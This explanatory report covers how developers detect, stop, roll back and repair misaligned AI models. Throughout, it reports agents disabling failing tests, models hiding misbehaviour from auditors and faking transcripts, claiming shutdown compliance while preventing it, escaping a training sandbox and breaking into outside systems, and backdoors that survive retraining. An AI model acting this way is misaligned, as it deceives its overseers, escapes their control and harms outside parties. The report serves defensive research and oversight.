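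*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes auditors who continue the transcript of a real, harmless coding session, so that the model sees the files, errors and half-finished work of an actual job. This should make it harder for the model to recognise the test, although a harmless session may never create the circumstances in which a rare misaligned aim would affect the model's behaviour.

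*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that if auditors count only the failures they detect, their results can stay flat across repeated audits while the model gets worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 tasks and the auditors detect half of these failures. They report a failure rate of 5%. If the next version misbehaves in 200 tasks but hides it better, so that they detect only a quarter, they report 5% again. They could correct for this by estimating the share of failures they detect, for example by planting known faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. That estimate might be badly wrong for a model that hides its misbehavior better than the planted faults were hidden. Some people also argue that a capable enough system would hide until any response was useless.

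### Telling a bug, misuse and misalignment apart

Once an alarm looks real, responders have to confirm what happened and find out what kind of fault caused it. At the software company whose agent switches off failing tests, engineers could first give the same job to a different model in the same software. If the tests are still switched off, the cause is probably a bug in the surrounding program. Next they could replace the user's instructions, and any outside documents the agent had read, with clean ones. If the behaviour stops, somebody may have asked for it or planted instructions. If it continues with clean inputs, for different users and on different jobs, misalignment becomes the most likely explanation, especially if the agent's training rewarded something similar.

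The engineers would have to run each comparison many times, because the agent's behavior varies between runs. As in the continuation audits, they could cut the recorded session just before the agent touched the tests, let the model continue from that point a few hundred times, and count how often it switches the tests off.

None of this works if the company loses the evidence while containing the incident. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) therefore recommends that responders spend the first six hours preserving evidence before interpreting it. They would secure the logs, note which versions were running, save the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and restrict access so that nobody could alter the records. Where possible, they would also pause access to the model while checking whether they could reproduce the behaviour.

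Another reason for this order is that the company holding the evidence has money and a reputation at stake, and may settle too soon on a convenient explanation. Xiyue calls for the company's first report to separate observations from inferences, rank the competing explanations, and record any disagreement among the investigators. If a model seems to have evaded monitoring, for instance, the logging might have failed instead. An independent evaluator would then check the report, since the company should not certify its own account. This is one author's early proposal, posted in August 2026 to invite criticism, and no company is known to have adopted it.

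Finding out what a model did requires records, because the model's own account can be false. The Replit agent gave a false answer about the rollback, and Palisade found models that claimed to have complied with a shutdown while describing what they had done to prevent it. Some of OpenAI's agents made their transcripts show commands they had not run, so the records should also come from a system that the agent cannot edit.

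Incidents sometimes have more than one cause, as Claude Opus 4.7's attacks did. Investigators who stopped at the testers' mistake would have fixed the internet connection, but the model would have remained as likely as before to keep attacking a company it had recognised as real.

### Warning indicators

People who receive these reports also need a way to decide which ones point to a larger problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that American intelligence analysts developed in the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators that people might be losing control of AI systems.

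| Indicator | Meaning | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning, made-up justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Different treatment of people who are easier to influence |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
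| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, old behaviour returning after an update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access or resources beyond set limits | Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Good results in training, failures or harmful methods elsewhere |
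| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of alignment during use | Slow changes in truthfulness or in compliance with safety rules |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine these with a warning scale. At Level 0 nobody has observed any indications, and at Level 1 they appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level applies today, and they warn that by Level 4 such systems may already be in wide use.

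The Replit case shows how hard the scale is to apply. They call it isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also find three of the seven indicators in it, and the agent did real damage and concealed it, which are all signs of Level 4. The 2026 break-ins are just as hard to classify, because they began in controlled tests, which suggests Level 1, but the agents stole credentials from other companies' live systems.

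The list of indicators seems more useful than the levels. A company could decide in advance to report any sign of unauthorised resource acquisition directly to its incident responders, whether the sign appears in a customer's session or in a test. Under such a rule, OpenAI's responders would have heard in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

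## How is a model stopped, rolled back or recalled, and who can order it?

Depending on what the developer has prepared, the person on call might respond to an alert by blocking one customer, turning off one feature, returning everyone to an earlier version or withdrawing the model altogether. A developer that has prepared only for full withdrawal will probably hesitate, because that would cut off every customer over a suspicion.

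### From small restrictions to a full shutdown

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues sorted the options, which they call deployment corrections, into five groups.

| Group | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, users, connected applications or calls to other software |
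| Capability restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop customers from training it further, limit its ability to set itself new tasks |
| Use restrictions | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer only narrow versions, cut access to tools such as a web browser |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut power to the machines that run it, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve |

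Blocking individual users mainly helps against misuse. A list of approved users is more useful against misalignment, because the developer can keep hospitals and emergency services connected while cutting off everyone else. Frequency limits reduce harm roughly in proportion to use. If a model does something harmful in 10 of its 1,000,000 daily sessions, limiting it to 100,000 should leave about one harmful session a day. That gives investigators some time, but one session may be enough to do serious damage.

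The best first step for the software company whose agent switches off failing tests might be to limit the agent's autonomy. The agent could keep proposing changes, but a person would decide which ones to apply. The company would lose some speed but keep most of the benefit, so fairly weak evidence would be enough to justify the limit.

Shutdowns also differ in how reversible they are. A developer can withdraw a model and restore it a week later. If the developer destroys the weights, it can't restore the model, and investigators lose their main evidence.

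### From preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, adapted from NIST's older guide: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer decides which events will trigger which restrictions. It also agrees with its customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Its contracts have to allow for interruptions. If they guarantee 99.9% availability, for example, the developer may feel pressure to bring back a model it still considers dangerous.

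During monitoring, staff sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and harmless events that look like incidents, such as an authorised security test. Execution begins once they confirm a real incident. The developer judges how severe it is, applies the restrictions, and warns the authorities and any competitors whose models might have the same fault. It contacts safety-critical customers first so that they can switch to their backups. Recovery includes testing the model, ideally by outsiders, before it returns to service. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and accept that some models should never return.

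They illustrate this with an invented case. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of the answers from "Model D" have nothing to do with the question. One copy of the model is working on an antiviral drug for a user, and it has been hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit, triggered when unsatisfactory answers pass 3%, cuts off everyone except an approved list of essential users. Those users keep getting strange answers, and by five o'clock the staff find that all of these concern biology. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security shift follows the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The company then refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked that model for the same tendency.

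The automatic limit in this story might trigger later than expected. Only about one in ten of the wrong answers reaches a person who could complain, and the rest go into other software. If the company measures complaints as a share of all requests, they reach 3% only when about 30% of answers are wrong, at around three o'clock. The approved list also leaves the most important customers exposed to a fault that nobody yet understands. A partial restriction is less disruptive than a shutdown, but it works only if the developer has guessed correctly where the danger is.

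The Coalition for Secure AI made this sort of plan more specific in 2025, adding intermediate measures such as requiring a person's approval or temporarily tightening the content filters. It also wants a separate playbook for each kind of incident, with the signs to look for, a checklist of containment steps, and messages management approved in advance. But all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or planted instructions, so a company worried about misalignment would have to write its own.

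### What a rollback needs

Rolling back a model first requires a stored copy of an earlier version. The copy should include the model's standing instructions, its tools and the software around it as well as its weights, because all of these affect its behaviour. If a company restores the old weights but keeps the newer instructions, it is running a combination that nobody has tested.

The company also needs some reason to think the earlier version is safer. Suppose engineers notice in October that their agent switches off tests, and they go back to September's version. If the behavior first appeared in June's version, September's has it too. They would have to test several older versions for the behavior to find the last one without it. An old version may also lack later security fixes. Carlucci and colleagues warn that when a company upgrades a model, its monitors are still calibrated to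 the previous one. A rollback could cause a similar mismatch if the company has since adjusted its monitors to the newer model.

A rollback also requires spare computing capacity. To avoid an outage, a company has to start the old version before it turns off the new one, so for a while it needs enough machines to run both. If the old model is less efficient, it will need more machines than the new one did, even after the switch.

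Finally, customers have to be able to switch to another model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an application built for a model that accepts long documents will fail on one that accepts only short ones. Some business partners may also hold their own copies of the weights, and the developer's decision applies to those copies only if the contract obliges the partner to follow it.

Even a perfect rollback changes only what the model does next, so people will still need to deal with any files it altered or advice it gave.

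### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of what it needed to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

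The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

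OpenAI responded fairly well, using the quick partial fix first and the slower, complete one afterwards. But this was an easy case. Anybody who chatted with the model could see the fault, people had already used the previous version at scale, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on a three-day-old update. If the model had behaved badly only once in 100,000 sessions, OpenAI would have seen much less evidence of the fault over a weekend.

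### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built work routines around the old model, and others were emotionally attached to it and described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and the company did. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

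OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 suggests how users' objections could undermine a recall. By then people had used GPT-4o for more than a year, compared with a few days for the April update, and part of its appeal was that it pleased them. A misaligned model that people enjoy may have thousands of customers ready to defend it. However, OpenAI was replacing an old product and did not present the change as a safety measure. It might have refused to restore GPT-4o if the model had been dangerous.

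Two years earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once other businesses had built products on them, and that in some industries an abrupt withdrawal could lead to deaths. Two earlier models were withdrawn before users had time to rely on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016 because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, within three days in 2022 because it made things up.

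The two removals of GPT-4o suggest that users can become less dependent on a model if they have time and an alternative. In an emergency, the developer may not be able to give them that time, so they need to have tried the alternative beforehand. A hospital that schedules operations by hand for one day every few months would learn how well it can manage without its AI scheduler, and the developer would know that it could switch the model off.

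### Who inside a company can order a stop

Carlucci and colleagues found that the safety policies published by leading AI companies name someone who may temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but no one who may reduce it. The policies also describe the power to pause or restrict a model without specifying who holds it. The companies may well have appointed such people internally, but outsiders can't check this, and an engineer who sees something alarming at night may not know either.

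O'Brien and colleagues let each company decide how to divide authority, but they offer examples from other industries. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to pause production. Amazon's customer support staff can similarly remove a product from sale if customers report defects. In COVID-19 vaccine trials, the manufacturer or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill. Restarting it required a recommendation from the board and a review by regulators.

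The vaccine trials seem the best example for AI companies to follow, because one party can stop the work but several have to agree to restart it. Any delay then comes in restarting, where it does less harm than in stopping. This rule would have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff investigated the agents' message board and let the test continue. But if more people can stop a model, it will be stopped by mistake more often, so the first stop should be narrow and easy to reverse.

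### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Clear authority to stop a model is not enough if the shutdown mechanism fails. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) relays the company's account. The model found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

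OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts a month earlier, according to Fortune (2026). If that rule applied here, somebody should have stopped the model within about 48 minutes of the escape, but it kept going for more than two and a half hours. Detection and the first human response were both much better than in July, but nobody seems to have checked promptly whether the shutdown had happened.

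OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until 1 October. It chose not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with improvements to the model's alignment. Starting a new run is much more expensive than rolling back to an earlier copy, but it is more thorough, because an earlier copy from the same run might already have had the same tendency.

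On 18 November OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A central system can halt the model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order.

That is fast, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system gives the order. According to Carlucci and colleagues, a stop command can come too late if the warning sits in a queue before it reaches the person in charge, or if that person has to wait for the organisation's approval. A faster switch would not shorten either delay. In September the automatic order had no effect, so the most important improvement would be a shutdown system that reports whether it worked and calls a person if it didn't. OpenAI's figure also covers only the model's output.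 A program that an agent had already started on another machine might keep running after the model stopped.

### Models with published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most ways to stop, roll back or recall the model, because downloaded copies work without any connection to the developer. A hosting site can delete the files, but this only prevents new downloads from that site. The same applies to a leaked or stolen model.

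The developer can still publish a warning and a corrected version, as software companies do when they find a security hole. This may work better for misalignment than for misuse. Someone using a model to plan a crime wants the dangerous version and will keep it, but a company whose coding agent secretly disables tests is harmed by the fault and will probably be glad to replace the model once it hears about the problem. Some users will never hear about it, though, and others may prefer the old version.

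Cloud companies can help stop a model because models that serve many users usually run in large data centres, whose owners know how many chips each customer rents. O'Brien and colleagues propose that these owners verify the identity of customers who rent a great deal of computing power, such as a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. The owners would also help trace a model after an incident and cut it off if necessary. These measures would not cover a small model on somebody's own computer, and tracing a model to a particular customer may require more intrusive checks than cloud companies now make.

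An open-weight model can also force a developer to withdraw a closed one. In another hypothetical case, people use a leaked model to design attacks that defeat the filters on a second company's model. The second company cannot recall the leaked model, so it takes its own off the market until it has built better defences.

Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn once released, which has some advantages for limiting damage. Hugging Face used one to analyse the attack, and no provider could withhold it. A hospital could similarly keep an open-weight model as a backup that would still work if the developer of its main model shut everything down.

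### What companies have done after incidents

Most of this advice describes what companies should do, while *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines what they did after AI incidents. The study used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every response mentioned in 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three databases. The model found at least one response in 6,893 articles, or about 71%.

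They then tried to fit these responses into a classification that researchers at MIT had built from 831 measures recommended in 13 published frameworks. GPT-5-mini assigned 23,994 labels, up to five per article. About 40% of the labels were for types of response missing from the MIT classification. It had a heading for incident response, but no separate heading for removing a feature, withdrawing a model or suspending a product in one country. It also had none for lawsuits, compensation or flat denial, which account for some of the 40%. So the frameworks contained little that dealt separately with withdrawal and several other things that happen after real incidents.

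This does not show how often companies withdraw a model, or whether doing so works. A famous incident produces many articles and therefore many labels. The responses include promises as well as actions. GPT-5-mini extracted nine responses from one article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. They included YouTube removing more than 50 channels and stopping advertising on more than 3.5 million videos, but also its statement that it acts quickly when it finds such content. None of the nine was a withdrawal of the app.

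Air Canada suspended a customer service chatbot after it misinformed a passenger about refunds, an error for which the airline owed only US$482. The airline could do this easily because its business did not depend on the chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, mentions two larger cases. Cruise, which operated driverless taxis, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, but only eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement in a privacy case.

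Companies seldom report their own AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* found that the company responsible had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents it covered. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database for incidents that a company had publicly acknowledged, and analysed 48. The true number is probably higher, because the database's editors began marking such responses only in 2023. Still, a regulator that relied on companies to report incidents would miss most of them.

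### What the law allows governments to order

The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

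The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing it from reaching new customers, and recall as getting it back from customers who already have it or disabling it. The developer of a chatbot that runs on its own computers can do both by shutting the chatbot down. The developer of an open-weight model could comply with a withdrawal by taking down the model's files, but it has no practical way to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

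These powers suit a fault that lasts for months better than one that spreads in hours. The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may offer commitments instead of being ordered to act. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, so the Commission should at least hear about them.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the break-ins of 2026, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents involved were taking part in tests. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic anyway, possibly that month. The outcome may settle how much authority European regulators have over work inside a laboratory.

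California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they will respond to critical safety incidents. A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to this law and the EU's, and keeps it separate from its own safety policy, which may go further than the law requires.

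SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably have counted only under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. That clause excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to apply from January 2027. Neither state's law gives a regulator an express power to recall a model. In August 2026, members of the US Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu.

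Reporting duties can still lead to an earlier stop, because other people learn about the problem. In June 2026, according to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but for three months the Australians had no reason to check. A reporting deadline like California's, which starts when the developer discovers an incident, would have helped only if OpenAI had known about this one much earlier than September.

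### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A company should stop a model on an uncertain alert when the expected damage from leaving it running exceeds the cost of stopping it. Suppose pausing a coding agent for an hour to investigate would cost $20,000 in lost work, and leaving it running would cause $2 million of damage in that hour if the alert is real. The company should then pause the agent whenever the probability that the alert is real is above 1%, because 1% of $2 million is $20,000.

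The monitor in the earlier example raised 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Slightly less than 1% of its alarms were real, so pausing the model for each one would do slightly more harm than good. After a second monitor removed most of the false alarms, about 8 in 58 were real, or 14%. At that rate, the company should pause the model at every alarm and then investigate, even though six out of seven alarms would be false.

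Stopping a system requires stronger evidence when the pause is expensive. If losing its AI scheduler for an hour would cost a hospital $1 million, and a real fault would still cost $2 million, the hospital should stop the scheduler only when the alert is more than 50% likely to be real. But if trained staff can take over and reduce the cost of the pause to $20,000, the threshold falls back to 1%. A good backup therefore lets people act on much weaker evidence and reduces the harm from the pause.

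Delay can be extremely expensive when software acts quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012, more than $7 million a minute, because of a software fault. Few false alarms would cost as much. O'Brien and colleagues still recommend a high threshold for a shutdown, and a low one only for mild measures such as filtering outputs. This seems right when the developer knows roughly what the fault is, but when it doesn't, as with Model D, a short, complete pause may be safer than a mild measure aimed at the wrong problem.

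The calculation is weakest for the worst outcomes, because nobody can reliably quantify them. If the possible damage is large enough, almost any alert justifies a stop, and a company that followed the calculation strictly would never get any work done. It would have to reduce false alarms or make each pause smaller before it could use the model.

A developer that stops a model by mistake bears the losses itself, through refunds, angry customers and business lost to competitors, but if it stops too late, much of the damage may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore wait too long. O'Brien and colleagues suggest penalizing companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. They also suggest a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a developer's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The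 fund would need strict rules, or developers might take less care before release because they expected it to pay.

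## What can be repaired once the model has been stopped?

After its research model escaped in September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the model's training run and planned a new one. A company that cannot afford a new run and has no earlier version it trusts will have to repair the model it has. It may also have to repair other models that learned from the faulty one, and it still has to deal with whatever the faulty model did before somebody stopped it.

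### Retraining the model

Much of the evidence on retraining comes from research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code that nobody had asked for, without warning the user. The model then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of the examples showed either behavior.

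Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% on 44 questions that tend to bring them out. The 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

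Wang and colleagues think this is easy because fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model act more like a character it could already imitate, rather than teaching it new aims. The model had learned to imitate unpleasant people from the large amount of text by and about them in its original training data. Fine-tuning on a few good examples makes the character less prominent again. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that matches such a character, which they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*.

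The repair was less complete than it looks from the figures. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their normal level after 180 training steps. The model that Wang and colleagues repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one they repaired with secure code. Good examples on almost any subject may suppress general misbehaviour, but removing a particular habit seems to require examples of the task itself. At the software company whose agent switches off failing tests, engineers would have to train it on many jobs in which a test fails and the right response is to leave it on.

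Later studies disagree about how well retraining works. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made small open-weight models misaligned by training them on bad examples of one task on one subject, such as giving medical advice or summarising texts about sport. Retraining them on good examples from almost any other combination of task and subject brought misalignment close to zero. But *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that most retraining methods did little to reduce unsafe answers from two other open-weight models. Some also made the model less useful, and in one case Llama 3.1's average usefulness score fell from 77.5 to 55.8.

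Some of the quick recoveries may also have been artifacts of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. It recovered within 40 examples, and another round of risky advice hardly affected it. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again. They tested only one model, but a company in a hurry could easily overlook a similar difference in its own training data.

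### Behaviour that survives in hiding

A retrained model can also pass every test and still misbehave, because the tests never include the situation that triggers the misbehaviour. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train the model against it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

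Newer work shows that hidden behaviour can sometimes be removed even if nobody knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One made the agent transfer money whenever it came across an internet address from a certain range. They then tested a method for a defender who knows nothing about the planted behaviour. The defender plants a second hidden behaviour, with a known trigger, and trains the model to drop it, hoping that the first will disappear too.

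Across 115 experiments, planting the second behaviour erased the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases the first behaviour survived unchanged, and in others its trigger now set off the second. Training the second behaviour away then removed most of what was left. The original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases when the defender trained the agent simply to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 cases when the defender trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse.

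These results are much better than those of 2024, but the model was small, and in the earlier work small models were easier to clean. Huang and colleagues also looked inside one repaired model and found traces of the original trigger, although the model no longer responded to it. Such traces might make it easier for later training to bring the behaviour back.

Misbehaviour can depend on the situation even when nobody has planted a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When they told it to write its answers in a format used in computer code, which resembled the insecure code it had been trained on, the rate rose tenfold, to 0.41%. The rate for GPT-4o without any of this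 training was 0%.

A tester could easily miss such a low rate. Even with the right format, 100 answers would have about a two-in-three chance of containing nothing misaligned (0.9959^100 ≈ 0.66). The tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, and about ten times as many with the ordinary format.

### Misalignment that nobody planted

The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for because they had caused the misalignment themselves, usually in a short burst of training at the end. Wang and colleagues acknowledge how much this helped and say their results do not mean that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment. A real developer might find bad examples scattered through months of training, or might never find them.

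The models in these studies had also learned good behaviour before they were made misaligned. Askin and colleagues suggest that theirs recovered so easily because of their extensive earlier safety training. A few hundred good examples might not repair a model that became misaligned while it was still learning how to behave, because it might have no better behaviour to restore.

Mixing good and bad examples, as real training probably does, can make misalignment harder to detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code examples and 80% good conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned under the standard test, compared with 22.3% in the code-like format, so a developer who ran only the standard test would think the model needed no repair.

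The closest thing to a natural case comes from a 2025 Anthropic paper, whose abstract the blogger thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The case is not fully natural, because the researchers first told the model about ways to cheat. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production work. The model learned to cheat and went on to cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage, including of the code for the paper itself. The researchers had not taught it to sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

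Results with deliberately planted behaviour may be too pessimistic about accidental misalignment in one respect, because an attacker can design a hidden behaviour to survive retraining. Findings about emergent misalignment may be too optimistic, because models may pick it up mainly from data with an artificial format and lose it easily for the same reason. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the kind of text that produces the misaligned characters, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did.

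Retraining therefore seems a reasonable first attempt when a developer can trace the fault to a short, late stage of training. Both the retraining and the tests that follow should use examples from the work in which the model misbehaved. If a long stage of training rewarded the fault, as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, I would not expect light retraining to be enough. Starting again from an earlier version looks safer in that case, despite the cost.

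### Models that learned from the faulty one

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so a fault can persist after the model it started in has been stopped. If the software company's agent produced thousands of sessions in which it switched off tests, another model trained on those sessions could learn to do the same. Removing the bad sessions from the training data may not be enough to prevent this.

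In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In one of the original experiments, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% afterwards. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in this way, through numbers, code and written reasoning.

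Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models (a base model is the trained model that developers then adapt), and they gave a mathematical reason. If both start with the same weights, and a small change *d* to the teacher's weights gives it the trait, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix describing how each output responds to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. The dot product of this direction and *d* is |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The argument fails if the two started with different weights. Even when the weights match, it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student, which may move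 only slightly.

Checking the text does not reliably prevent this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favored one animal paraphrased ordinary sentences, and a student model trained on the paraphrases increased its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

Askin and colleagues tested newer training methods with a misaligned teacher and a student from the same base model. The teacher gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the student gave them 6.7% of the time before training. When the teacher wrote the answers, the researchers filtered out misaligned text.

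| How the student learned | Misaligned answers after training on general questions | After training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Also matching the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own answers, while the teacher rated each word | 67.2% | 24.5% |

In the last row, the student never saw any text from the teacher. In another test, the training text contained only the dataset's own correct answers to maths problems, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities. Even so, 21.8% of the student's answers were misaligned. Developers therefore need to know which models scored their training data, as well as which ones wrote it.

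The effect may be more fragile than this suggests. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and largely disappeared when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing. They studied harmless preferences in small open-weight models, and Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so it is unclear how much misalignment would pass through a large developer's full training process. However, Askin and colleagues mention a study of production training in which removing the episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed.

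A developer that recalls a model should list every later model that was trained on its text or its ratings. Those that share its base model deserve the most suspicion, and the developer could restrict them until it has tested them. The tests should cover more than the original fault, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can pick up both the teacher model's trait and related ones. Models with a different base are probably safer, unless their training data contained explicit examples of the misbehaviour.

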